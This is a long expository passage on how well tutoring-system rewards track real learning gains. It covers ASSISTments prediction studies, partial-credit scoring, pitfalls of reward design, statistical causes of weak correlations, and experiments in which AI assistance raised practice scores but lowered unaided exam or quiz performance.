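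Counting hints alone reduced the error by only about 0.3 points out of 54 in each year, and the mixed model for 2005–06 included no hint counts. Much of the improvement came from the simpler questions, how quickly students answered, and how many attempts they made.

The mixed models still predicted exam scores well for new students. When Feng fitted a model to one year's data and tested it on the other year's, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.83 with the actual scores, whichever year was used for fitting. The errors were larger, at 5.82 and 6.55 points, partly because the 2006 exam was easier. Correcting for a three-point shift in difficulty reduced them to 5.16 and 5.80.

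One objection to these comparisons is that a tutor could spend the time used for help on giving more problems instead. *Can We Get Better Assessment From A Tutoring System* (Feng and Heffernan, 2010) therefore limited both kinds of prediction to 40 minutes of each student's logged work. For the right-or-wrong prediction, only time on the main problems counted, so 40 minutes covered 22 problems on average in the first year and 31 in the second. For the other prediction, time spent on help also counted, so 40 minutes covered only 11 and 13.

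The measures that included help covered at most half as many problems but explained more variance. They explained 24.0 per cent instead of 17.4 for 628 students in the first year, and 42.6 per cent instead of 37.7 for 764 students in the second. The advantage was less certain when Feng and Heffernan used the first year's data to make predictions for students they had left out of the fitting. The average error fell only from 9.01 to 8.70 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

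A model might also predict well only because of quirks in one particular exam. Feng, Beck and colleagues checked this in *Can an Intelligent Tutoring System Predict Math Proficiency* (2008) by following 392 students to their next state exam two years later. An estimate of ability based only on right-or-wrong marks correlated with the later scores at 0.628. A predicted eighth-grade score that also used help, attempts and time correlated at 0.728, almost the same as the real eighth-grade score at 0.731. The extra measures seem to have captured something lasting about the students' mathematics.

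### Partial credit for hints and extra attempts

The exam studies summarise months of work by each student. In *The “Assistance” Model*, Wang and Heffernan (2011) looked at single problems instead, using ASSISTments data from 200 students aged 12 to 14. They grouped solved problems by how many attempts and hints the student needed, then calculated how often students got the next problem right for each group.

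| Share of available hints used | One attempt | Two to five attempts | Six or more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Up to half | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| More than half but not all | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Standard marking gives 1 to the top left cell and 0 to the other eleven. Students who needed a few attempts but no hints got the next problem right 72 per cent of the time, almost as often as those who were right at once (74 per cent). Yet they get a 0, the same mark as students who used every hint and then got the next problem right only 39 per cent of the time.

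The table predicted poorly on its own. Wang and Heffernan measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the table scored 0.61. Knowledge tracing, a standard method that estimates from a student's past right and wrong answers whether the student has learned a skill, scored 0.733. Combining it with the table gave 0.737, a small but statistically reliable gain. Adding the table to performance factor analysis, another standard method, gave a larger gain, from 0.700 to 0.718.

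The gain for knowledge tracing was probably so small because a sequence of marks contains some of the missing information. A student who understood little of a hinted answer is likely to get a later problem wrong, and that error appears in the marks. Giving different behaviours the same reward value therefore reduces predictive accuracy less when rewards are frequent and the behaviours affect later rewards differently.

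A tutor can keep a single score and subtract credit for help. *Optimizing Partial Credit Algorithms to Predict Student Performance* (Ostrow, Donnelly and Heffernan, 2015) compared 441 such scoring rules on 866,862 problems that 20,206 students had worked on. The rules combined 21 penalties per hint with 21 per attempt, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and no score could fall below 0. The study used each rule's score on one problem to predict success on the next. Setting both penalties to 1 reproduces right-or-wrong marking.

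That marking was among the worst combinations, and penalties of 0.3 or less worked best. The differences were small, though, with the combinations explaining between 7.0 and 9.1 per cent of the variance. The size of the penalty per attempt made a reliable difference, but the size of the penalty per hint did not. Judging by Wang and Heffernan's table, heavy penalties for attempts may do badly because they lower the scores of students who recover without hints to the level of those who needed the answer. Ostrow and colleagues suspect that the hint penalty mattered less because students used hints less often than repeated attempts, and the number of hints they used varied less.

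Their results also show that merging scores can be nearly harmless. With both penalties at 0.1, students with a full score got the next problem right 80 per cent of the time, and those with a score of 0 did so 47 per cent of the time. For the six scores from 0.1 to 0.6, the rate stayed between 57 and 59 per cent, so a designer could replace them with one score and predict success on the next problem almost as well. But that success is itself a right-or-wrong mark from the same tutor, and a student can get the next problem right without having learned anything that lasts until an exam.

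### Hint use as a symptom

None of these studies shows that hints reduce learning, because students who ask for hints differ from those who don't. Suppose hints add 4 points to the exam score of every student who uses them, but only students who would otherwise score 20 ask for hints, while the rest score 40 without them. Hint users then average 24 and the others 40, even though the hints helped everyone who used them.

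Wang and Heffernan interpret a need for help in their data as a sign that the student knows less. In Feng's mixed model for 2004–05, one more hint request per question lowers the predicted exam score by 3.2 points. Hint requests may reflect weaker knowledge there too, so removing the hints would not necessarily raise scores by that amount. Measuring the effect of hints requires experiments that control who receives help, and some of these have found that help lowers later performance.

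An evaluator can use hint counts to predict outcomes without knowing whether hint use is a cause or a symptom of students' difficulties. The distinction matters a great deal in training, because if hint use is mainly a symptom, a tutor that loses reward for each hint will learn to withhold help from the students who need it most.

The scoring rule also affects how well hint use indicates low knowledge. Ostrow and colleagues write that students avoid hints because they lose credit for asking, and that once they have lost it, they often click straight through to the answer. In their data, 56 per cent of wrong first attempts ended this way. If the penalty were small, stronger students would probably use more hints, making hint use a weaker sign of low knowledge. The penalty that best fitted the old data might therefore not fit data collected after its introduction.

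### Training rewards and measuring scales

A coarse reward can be enough for training, which only has to find the best policy, but evaluation also has to rank the imperfect ones. If a robot's task is to open a door, a reward of 1 for an open door and 0 for a closed one is enough to define success. However, a robot that turned the handle without opening the door scores the same as one that never moved, so comparing the two requires a finer measure.

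The tutor's points in the invented example fall short even by the training standard, because hinted success ties with unaided success at the top. A reward of 1 for unaided success and 0 for everything else would break the tie. For students who cannot yet solve any problem alone, however, that reward is 0 both for a tutor that lets them fail, which produces a gain of 0.05, and for one that shows them solutions, which produces a gain of 0.20. An evaluator could not tell these tutors apart by their reward, and training would not favour the better one unless the solutions led to unaided successes later in the set. The defence therefore works only if the reward ranks the best available choice first for every kind of student, including those for whom the best behaviour is out of reach.

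A scale that measures outcomes well can still be a bad training reward. The scale that reached a correlation of 0.93 gave 0.3 for no success and 0 for hinted success. A tutor trained on it would get more reward for letting a student fail than for giving a hint that led to a right answer, although both bring the same gain. The 0.3 is the correct average for the original mix of failures and displayed solutions, but training would change that mix.

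Even people who know reinforcement learning well find it hard to write a reward that leads to the policy they want. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 such people, mostly doctoral students, a simple task. A simulated agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Participants had to set four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

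Participants could have used a correct reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 per cent of participants added something to guide the agent, and 16 of the 30 final rewards failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues tested each reward by calculating its best policy and checking whether that policy kept the agent fed for as long as the best policy under the correct reward. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

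One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry, 0.5 for being only thirsty and −0.05 for being both. This seemingly sensible ranking worked when the food and water were close together. But in the hardest layout of this participant's grid, they were nine steps apart, so an agent leaving the water had only about a 39 per cent chance ($0.9^9$) of reaching the food before becoming thirsty. Staying beside the water earned 0.5 on most steps, and the best policy under this reward was to stay there and remain hungry.

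Most participants (83 per cent) chose their reward values by asking how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. In effect, they rated each state on its own, but the algorithm maximises the total reward over time.

The result shows that a finer reward can be worse, since the correct reward had two values and many of the failed ones had three or four. But it comes from a single toy task, in which the researchers could write down the true goal exactly and check every reward against it. A tutor's designers have no such formula for learning, so they might not notice a similar mistake until they saw exam results.

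Booth and colleagues also found that the same reward can work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. When they changed only the discount factor, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (Kendall's $\tau$, which runs from −1 to 1, was between 0.04 and 0.12). A measure used to compare algorithms must not depend on the learner in this way, because it would favour the algorithm for which the designer had tuned the reward.

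They advise defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as an adjustable setting that helps the algorithm learn. A tutoring team could then adjust the training reward as often as it liked while judging every version of the tutor by the same measures: exam gains and separate counts of unaided successes, hinted successes, failures and displayed solutions.

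## How thresholds, ceilings and averaging change a correlation

A tutor's reward can depend on exactly what students learn and still correlate weakly with their exam gains. The previous section showed that rewarding hinted and unaided success equally limits the correlation. Cut-offs, noise, scales on which many scores bunch together, and a narrow range of policies can lower it further, while averaging can raise or lower it.

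### Cutting a score into pass and fail

Suppose a grader marks each student's work, and the marks and exam gains together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a correlation of $r$. The tutor earns 1 for a mark above a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Put both scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and call the cut-off $c$ and the share of students who pass $p$. Students with a mark of $x$ gain $rx$ on average. The covariance between reward and gain is therefore $r\,\phi(c)$, where $\phi(c)$ is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. Dividing by the reward's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, gives

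$$r_{\text{pass/fail}} = r \times \frac{\phi(c)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

| Share of students who pass | Factor | A correlation of 0.40 becomes | Explained variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.23 | 34% |
| 1% | 0.27 | 0.11 | 7% |

A threshold with a 90 per cent pass rate reduces the correlation by the same factor as one with a 10 per cent pass rate.

*The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) expresses this loss in participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, a study needs 84 people if it uses the full scores and 133 if it cuts them at the average. If it cuts them one standard deviation from the average, it needs about 130 per cent more people than with the full scores.

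In a small sample, splitting a score at a threshold can seem to strengthen its correlation with another measure. In *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) drew 10,000 random samples of 50 people from a population with a correlation of 0.30. Splitting one score at the median raised the correlation in 2,430 of the samples. With 300 people per sample, it did so in only 434. A team that tries out a pass mark on 50 students could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it improved the reward.

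The correlation falls further if the human outcome is also pass or fail, such as passing the course. If half the students pass on each measure, the correlation falls from $r$ to $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so 0.40 becomes 0.26. Cohen calculated this drop by applying the factor for a single cut twice, a mistake that MacCallum and colleagues correct. The mistake makes little difference at 0.40, but at 0.90 Cohen's method gives 0.57 instead of the correct 0.71.

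These factors assume that scores follow a bell curve. Cohen estimated that they might be 1 to 15 per cent higher in real data, and noted that a cut can raise the correlation if the outcome jumps at a certain score. That could happen with a licensing exam, where one more mark changes little except at the pass mark.

The cut-off lowers the correlation too little to explain the statistics tutor's results. The tutor's points had a correlation of about 0.12 with exam gains. If the 80 per cent cut-off had lowered the correlation as much as a cut-off at the median would, the original marks would have had a correlation of only 0.15. Even with a pass rate of 10 per cent, their correlation would have been 0.21.

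A cut-off can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose one tutor's students have an average mark of 70 with a standard deviation of 20, and another's have an average of 74 with a standard deviation of 5. With a cut-off of 80, about 31 per cent of the first tutor's students pass but only 12 per cent of the second's. Comparing the average marks would correct the order, but adding more students to the pass rates would only make the wrong order look more certain.

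### Scores that pile up at one end

A test that is too easy gives its top mark to students who differ a lot in ability. If scores would otherwise follow a bell curve and half the students reach the maximum, the correlation with another normally distributed score falls to 0.86 of its original value. If 90 per cent reach it, the correlation falls to 0.52 of its original value. A test that is too hard lowers the correlation in the same way, by giving its bottom mark to students who differ a lot in ability.

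*CogEvol* (2026), a report on models that turn course briefs into slides and interactive web pages, describes a reward with this problem. The reward relies partly on other AI models that judge the pages' appearance and content. At first, the judges' instructions did not describe an ordinary or a good page. On 500 pages from the larger of two untuned models, the score for scientific correctness averaged 4.88 out of 5, and 91 per cent of pages got the top mark. The model's quality score averaged above 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the team added a description of each grade, the average score for scientific correctness fell to 3.54, and 3 per cent of pages got the top mark.

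The team compared both versions with human ratings of 128 pages. The full score also includes checks of how a page looks on smaller screens and whether its controls work.

| Score | Instructions | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges only | Old | 0.609 | 0.672 |
| AI judges only | New | 0.715 | 0.741 |
| Full score | Old | 0.620 | 0.711 |
| Full score | New | 0.675 | 0.749 |

Lowering every score by the same amount, or stretching the scale evenly, would have left both coefficients unchanged, so the new instructions must have separated pages that had previously scored about the same. They may also have given the judges a better idea of what to look for, so removing the ceiling may not explain the whole improvement. The team also used agreement with human ratings to choose among candidate instructions, which could make the chosen version look better than it is. The 128 pages came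 from eight briefs and two models, one much weaker than the other, so part of every correlation in the table may reflect the difference between the models.

The full score also has a floor. Any page that fails the check of its controls gets 0, as 18 of the 128 pages did. With the new instructions, adding the extra checks raised Spearman's $\rho$ slightly but lowered Pearson's $r$ from 0.715 to 0.675. The human ratings of those 18 pages averaged 0.32 out of 5, so they belonged near the bottom of the ranking. But a score of 0 put them far below other poor pages, which probably weakened the straight-line relation that Pearson's $r$ measures. The CogEvol team accepts this disagreement because it does not want training to reward pages that look finished but don't work.

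A narrow range of scores is a problem only when the differences between scores are small compared with the noise. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares nine translation systems whose average human ratings span about 12 per cent of the scale. Automatic measures that work without a reference translation span only 3 to 6 per cent, and the paper warns that noise can easily change their rankings. Dividing all the human ratings by ten would also narrow their range, but it would shrink the noise by the same factor and leave their correlation with any other measure unchanged.

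### Noise in points and exam gains

The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. One can estimate it from the correlation between two equivalent versions of a test. If the luck in one measure is unrelated to the luck in the other, Spearman's attenuation formula gives the correlation that a study should expect to observe:

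$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_{R}\,\rho_{H}}$$

Here $\rho_R$ and $\rho_H$ are the reliabilities of the reward and the human return. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the weakened correlation. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* points out that it doesn't bring the observed correlation closer to the true one.

Gains from one exam to the next are often less reliable than the exam scores themselves, because they contain the luck of both exams. Suppose scores on each exam have a variance of 100, of which 80 comes from real differences between students and 20 from luck, so each exam has a reliability of 0.8. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, the variance of the gains is $100 + 100 - 2 \times 70 = 60$. Luck accounts for $20 + 20 = 40$ of that, which leaves 20 for real differences in how much students gained. The reliability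 of the gains is therefore 20/60, or about 0.33.

For a long time, researchers concluded from such calculations that gains were too unreliable to use. Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, object that the usual calculation assumes the scores are equally spread on both exams. If most students know little before a course, teaching may increase the spread. In the example above, doubling the second exam's standard deviation while keeping the same reliabilities and correlation raises the reliability of the gain to 0.55. They also argue that some luck affects a student the same way on both exams, especially if the exams are close together, so this luck partly cancels out of the gain.

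Neither argument shows that all gains are reliable, so researchers have to estimate the reliability of the gains in each study. If the reliability of the statistics tutor's gains was 0.33 and that of its points was 0.6, a correlation of 0.12 would correspond to a noise-free correlation of about 0.27. Even then, the points would explain only about 7 per cent of the variance in true gains. These numbers are only a rough guide, because that study's gain formula adjusts for prior scores, which complicates the calculation.

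A corrected correlation helps to show whether the reward measures the right thing, but the uncorrected one describes how well the actual points predict an individual student's gain. To reduce the noise itself, a team has to measure each student more. In the first example, doubling the length of both exams with equivalent problems would raise the reliability of the gain from 0.33 to 0.50.

### Testing only safe or similar policies

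If all the policies in a study earn about the same reward, there is little variation in reward for the human return to follow. Other influences on the human return stay as large as before, so the correlation falls. Suppose the correlation across a wide range of policies is $R$, and a study includes only policies whose rewards have $k$ times the original standard deviation. If the relation is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, the study should find

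$$r = \frac{kR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2 + k^2R^2}}$$

If the correlation over the full range of rewards is $R = 0.60$, halving the spread of the rewards lowers the correlation to 0.35, and reducing the spread to a quarter lowers it to 0.18. R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives the reverse calculation, Thorndike's Case 2, which estimates $R$ from the restricted correlation $r$.

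Gross and Fleischman, in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, explain when this correction is exact. The relationship must be a straight line with even scatter, and selection must depend only on the predictor, which here is the reward. The brain-stimulation trial violates the last condition because clinicians chose policies by how well they worked for patients.

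A wide range can also make a reward look more useful than it is. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) cites an argument by Clarke and Dietz that language models judging search results can agree well with people about a whole leaderboard and still fail to identify the best systems. A single very poor policy can account for much of the correlation, as in the simulated picture task. An evaluator then still doesn't know whether the reward ranks the two best policies correctly.

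Testing fewer systems doesn't necessarily narrow the range, though. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) presents a method for ranking systems that write reports. When its evaluation kept only the 12 of 59 runs that teams had given the highest priority, the method's rank correlation rose by just 0.01, while weaker versions of the method improved much more. The paper suggests that some teams had submitted several very similar systems, which the weaker versions could not reliably tell apart. Keeping only one of several similar runs can make the remaining runs easier to distinguish.

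### From single episodes to policy averages

A correlation of 0.15 across students can occur with either a perfect ranking of tutors or a completely reversed one. Suppose four tutors each teach the same number of students, and the standard deviation across all students is 2.5 for points and 0.10 for gains.

| Tutor | Average points | Average gain, case 1 | Average gain, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
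| A | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| B | 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| C | 6.0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| D | 6.5 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Correlation across tutors | | 1 | −1 |
| Correlation within each tutor | | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Correlation across all students | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In both cases, differences between the tutors' averages account for only 5 per cent of the variance in points and 5 per cent of the variance in gains. The other 95 per cent is variation among students with the same tutor. The three correlations are linked by

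$$r_{\text{students}} = \sqrt{b_R b_H}\; r_{\text{tutors}} + \sqrt{(1-b_R)(1-b_H)}\; r_{\text{within}}$$

where $b_R$ and $b_H$ are the shares of variance that lie between tutors. Case 1 gives $0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.105 = 0.15$, and case 2 gives $0.05 \times (-1) + 0.95 \times 0.211 = 0.15$. A small change in the relation among each tutor's own students is enough to hide a complete reversal between tutors.

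Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, derived an equivalent equation and used the 1930 US census to show how much correlations across groups can differ from those across individuals. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across nine large regions. The correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118 across individuals but −0.619 across the regions. Immigrants were more often illiterate than native-born people, but regions with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy rates.

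Scores for AI systems' answers often agree with human judgement better when they are averaged for each system than when they are compared answer by answer. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a study of question answering, the correlation between a language model's scores and human judgements was above 0.95 across systems in most conditions, but only about 0.6 to 0.8 on single answers. Averaging helps when the errors on individual answers are unrelated and cancel out.

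Averaging doesn't cancel errors that consistently favour certain systems. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five language models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. On single pairs, none of the models agreed well with the users. Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. When Han and Kim used each model's verdicts to rank the nine chatbots, the Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.97 for two models, 0.78 for two and 0.22 for one.

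The researchers also measured how many verdicts a judge needed to pick the same winner as the full set of human votes in at least 95 per cent of random samples. Users had a clear preference in 23 pairs of chatbots. The two best judges needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of these pairs, while samples of human votes needed 50 or more for eight pairs. The worst judge failed on 16 pairs even with 100 verdicts. It probably favoured the chatbot that users liked less in many of those pairs, in which case more verdicts would make it more likely to pick the wrong winner.

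With chatbots, researchers can also compare several systems on the same question. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) defines a "sample-level" correlation, which is calculated across systems for each item and then averaged over items. Differences in difficulty between items therefore can't distort it. The nearest equivalent for tutoring is to compare students who started with similar exam scores, because a student can learn the same material for the first time with only one tutor.

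Even with an unbiased reward, it takes many students to estimate a tutor's average accurately. In the invented example, neighbouring tutors' average gains differ by 0.02. For this difference to be twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, each tutor needs about 190 students. In the statistics tutor's fifth year, 140 students were divided among four policies, an average of 35 each.

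### One bit per episode

A sparse reward often records only whether a whole episode succeeded or failed. Suppose a new tutor raises every student's underlying score by a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the old tutor. If the reward records the full score, about 800 students per tutor are needed for the difference in average reward to be twice its standard error. If it records only pass or fail, each tutor needs about 1,260 students when half of the old tutor's students pass, 2,230 when 10 per cent pass and 10,100 when 1 per cent pass.

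The increase occurs because the reward is coarse and success is rare. Waiting until the end of the episode does not cause it, since a detailed final mark would need only the 800 students.

Averaging several pass-or-fail results per episode can recover much of the information that each one loses. Suppose a student works through 12 problems that depend on the same ability. Before conversion to pass or fail, the marks on any two problems have a correlation of 0.2, and half of all answers pass.

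| Score | Correlation with the student's ability |
|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail result | 0.36 |
| One full mark | 0.45 |
| Total of 12 pass-or-fail results | 0.80 |
| Total of 12 full marks | 0.87 |

The total of 12 bits correlates with ability much more strongly than one full mark does, and almost as strongly as the total of 12 full marks. A student just above the pass mark on one problem will often fall below it on another, so the total separates students whom a single cut-off would group together. This suggests that the statistics tutor's cut-off reduced the correlation less than in the earlier calculation for a single cut-off.

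Adding up results from 12 problems helps only if some students pass some problems and fail others. If every student passes either all 12 or none, the total contains no more information than the first answer. In that case, varying the difficulty of the problems would help more than adding similar ones.

Collecting more episodes gives a more precise estimate of a weak correlation across single episodes, but doesn't make the correlation stronger. It can also make each policy's average more accurate, which is enough for some of these problems.

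| Cause | Remedy | Can more data cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Different behaviours share a reward value | Record the behaviours separately | No |
| Cut-off between pass and fail | Keep the original score | Not for single episodes; usually for policy averages, unless the policies' scores differ in spread |
| Ceiling or floor | Change the difficulty or define the grades more clearly | Not for single episodes; sometimes for policy averages, if enough episodes stay off the limit |
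| Random noise | Use longer exams or repeated ratings | Yes, with more measurements per person; more people help only policy averages |
| Consistent bias towards some policies | Correct or replace the measure | No |
| Narrow range of policies | Test more varied policies where this is safe | Not with more episodes of the same policies |
| Episode-level correlation used to rank policies | Compare policy averages | Partly: more episodes settle the averages, but the correlation between them needs more policies |
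| One rare success per episode | Score several problems or steps | Yes for policy averages, but it may take thousands of episodes |

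## When help or gaming raises the reward but not the outcome

Longer exams and finer scales help only while people keep earning the reward in much the same way. Once students find an easier way to get right answers, their points may stop tracking learning or even move in the opposite direction.

A small model shows when this happens. Suppose a tutor earns a point for every right answer, and students copy a share $q$ of their answers from an AI tool. A copied answer is right with probability $c$, and an answer that a student works out is right with probability $s$. Students gain $g$ from each problem they work out and, to keep things simple, nothing from the ones they copy. The averages per problem are then

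$$\text{reward} = qc + (1-q)s, \qquad \text{gain} = (1-q)g$$

Teaching that raises both $s$ and $g$ increases both the reward and the gain. More copying always lowers the gain, but it raises the reward whenever $c$ is greater than $s$. Higher points would therefore predict larger gains across classes that differ mainly in teaching, but smaller gains across classes that differ mainly in copying. Copying raises the reward most for weak students, whose $s$ is lowest.

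### Practice and exam scores in a Turkish high school

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) measured how well nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey did with and without help. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classes. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Teachers had paired every exam problem with a practice problem on the same idea.

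The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to three conditions. The control classes practised with their books and notes. The "GPT Base" classes also had a GPT-4 chat window, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The "GPT Tutor" classes had the same model with extra instructions to give hints but never the full answer. Those instructions also included the teachers' solutions and students' common mistakes. Both practice and exam counted towards students' grades, so students had a reason to get the practice answers right by any means.

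Scores run from 0 to 1. For the two AI conditions below, each score is the control average plus the estimated effect, which is adjusted for earlier grades and other factors.

| Condition | Practice score | Change from control | Exam score | Change from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.28 | | 0.32 | |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | +48% | 0.27 | −17% |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | +127% | 0.32 | −1% (not significant) |

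Ranked from lowest to highest practice score, the control is 1, GPT Base is 2 and GPT Tutor is 3. If the control and GPT Tutor count as tied on the exam, their exam ranks are both 2.5 and GPT Base's is 1. The products of the deviations are then −0.5, 0 and 0.5, so Spearman's $\rho$ is exactly zero. Breaking the tie would make $\rho$ −0.5, but the exam difference between the control and GPT Tutor is only 0.004, less than its standard error of 0.013.

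With three conditions, the coefficient matters less than the comparisons between pairs of conditions. GPT Tutor scored higher than GPT Base on both practice and the exam, but GPT Base scored higher than the control on practice and lower on the exam. A school that chose the condition with the best practice scores would have picked GPT Tutor and lost almost nothing on the exam. If the only options were GPT Base and no AI, the same rule would have led the school to pick GPT Base, the one with the lower exam scores.

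The size of the harm is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for GPT Base covers drops from about 3 to about 30 per cent, and the simpler, preregistered comparison gives a drop of about 11 per cent.

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a crutch. In the fourth session, 62 per cent of students' first messages about a problem were either the pasted question or a request for the answer. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its mistakes lowered students' practice scores, and arithmetic errors lowered them about as much as logical errors, although students who followed the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.18 for students with below-median grades and by 0.10 for the rest, as one would expect if copying helps weak students most.

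GPT-4's mistakes also affected how informative the practice scores were. According to a regression that accounts for error rates, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 0.362 on problems where it made no mistakes, slightly more than the 0.337 for GPT Tutor. So GPT Tutor led to higher practice scores largely because GPT Base was so often wrong. Current models rarely get high-school mathematics wrong, so a plain chatbot like GPT Base might well produce the highest practice scores today. If it did, and the exam results stayed the same, the rank correlation would fall from 0 to −0.87.

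After each exam, students estimated how much they had learned and how well they had done, but their answers would not have exposed the problem. Students with GPT Base did worse than the control group but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Students with GPT Tutor did no better than the control group but thought they had done better. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help than the control group was, about two minutes more for GPT Base and nearly four minutes more for GPT Tutor.

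### Fractions, reading and programming

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in sessions of about 15 minutes. In the first experiment, adults recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a side panel. The assistant already had each solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. While they had the assistant, people solved more problems and skipped fewer than a control group that never had it. After losing it, they solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 74 per cent for the control group.

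Much of that gap may come from how the researchers filtered the participants. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a threshold that people with an assistant could meet without understanding fractions. After all exclusions, 97 per cent of the AI group remained but only 74 per cent of the control group. The second experiment filtered participants with an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank to 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 per cent for the control group (p = 0.019). In a third experiment, with reading questions, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent. In all three experiments, the test came straight after the practice and pay did not depend on right answers, so it is unclear whether the harm lasts or would appear when people have more at stake.

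In the second experiment, the AI group also reported how they had used the assistant. The 61 per cent who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. The 27 per cent who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12 per cent, who said they had not used the assistant, solved 89 per cent. They practised in much the same way as the control group, so their 12-point lead over that group probably reflects what kind of people chose not to use the assistant. Similar selection could explain part of the answer-seekers' low score, even though the groups did not differ significantly on the short pretest.

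*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 experienced programmers who had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. All 26 programmers with the assistant finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not finish the second. A reward for finished code would have slightly favoured the AI group, though a difference this small could be chance. But the AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI, a gap the paper puts at 17 per cent (p = 0.010). The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

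From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
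| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people in the first and fourth rows would look almost the same if you saw only their finished programs, but their quiz scores were 39 and 86 per cent. The table can help us decide what to record, but we can't use it to determine what each approach causes, because the groups are tiny and people chose their own approach. The Turkish school study provides better causal evidence because the researchers controlled which tutor each class had. Students with GPT Tutor scored 0.028 higher on the exam than students with GPT Base (p = 0.019).

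### When AI help improved unaided work

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that ordinary ChatGPT helped students learn. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's average of 56.3 per cent. A week later, they still scored 3.9 points higher.

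Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 standard deviations higher, which could have been due to the AI's writing. But they also rated the essays that the same students wrote a week later without AI 0.24 standard deviations higher, so in this case better assisted work was accompanied by more learning.

The results may differ from those of the fraction experiments because of how students spent their time. Students with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching, which probably helped them learn the facts on the test. Someone practising fractions learns by solving the problems and has no similar reading to do. Students in this experiment also knew that their performance would affect their pay. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell which of these mattered.

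The way students used AI seemed to matter here too. Among the AI users, 61 per cent worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, and 9 per cent had it do the work. Those who had it do the work wrote better first essays than the control group, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. Probably fewer than ten students used AI this way, so their results are weak evidence on their own.

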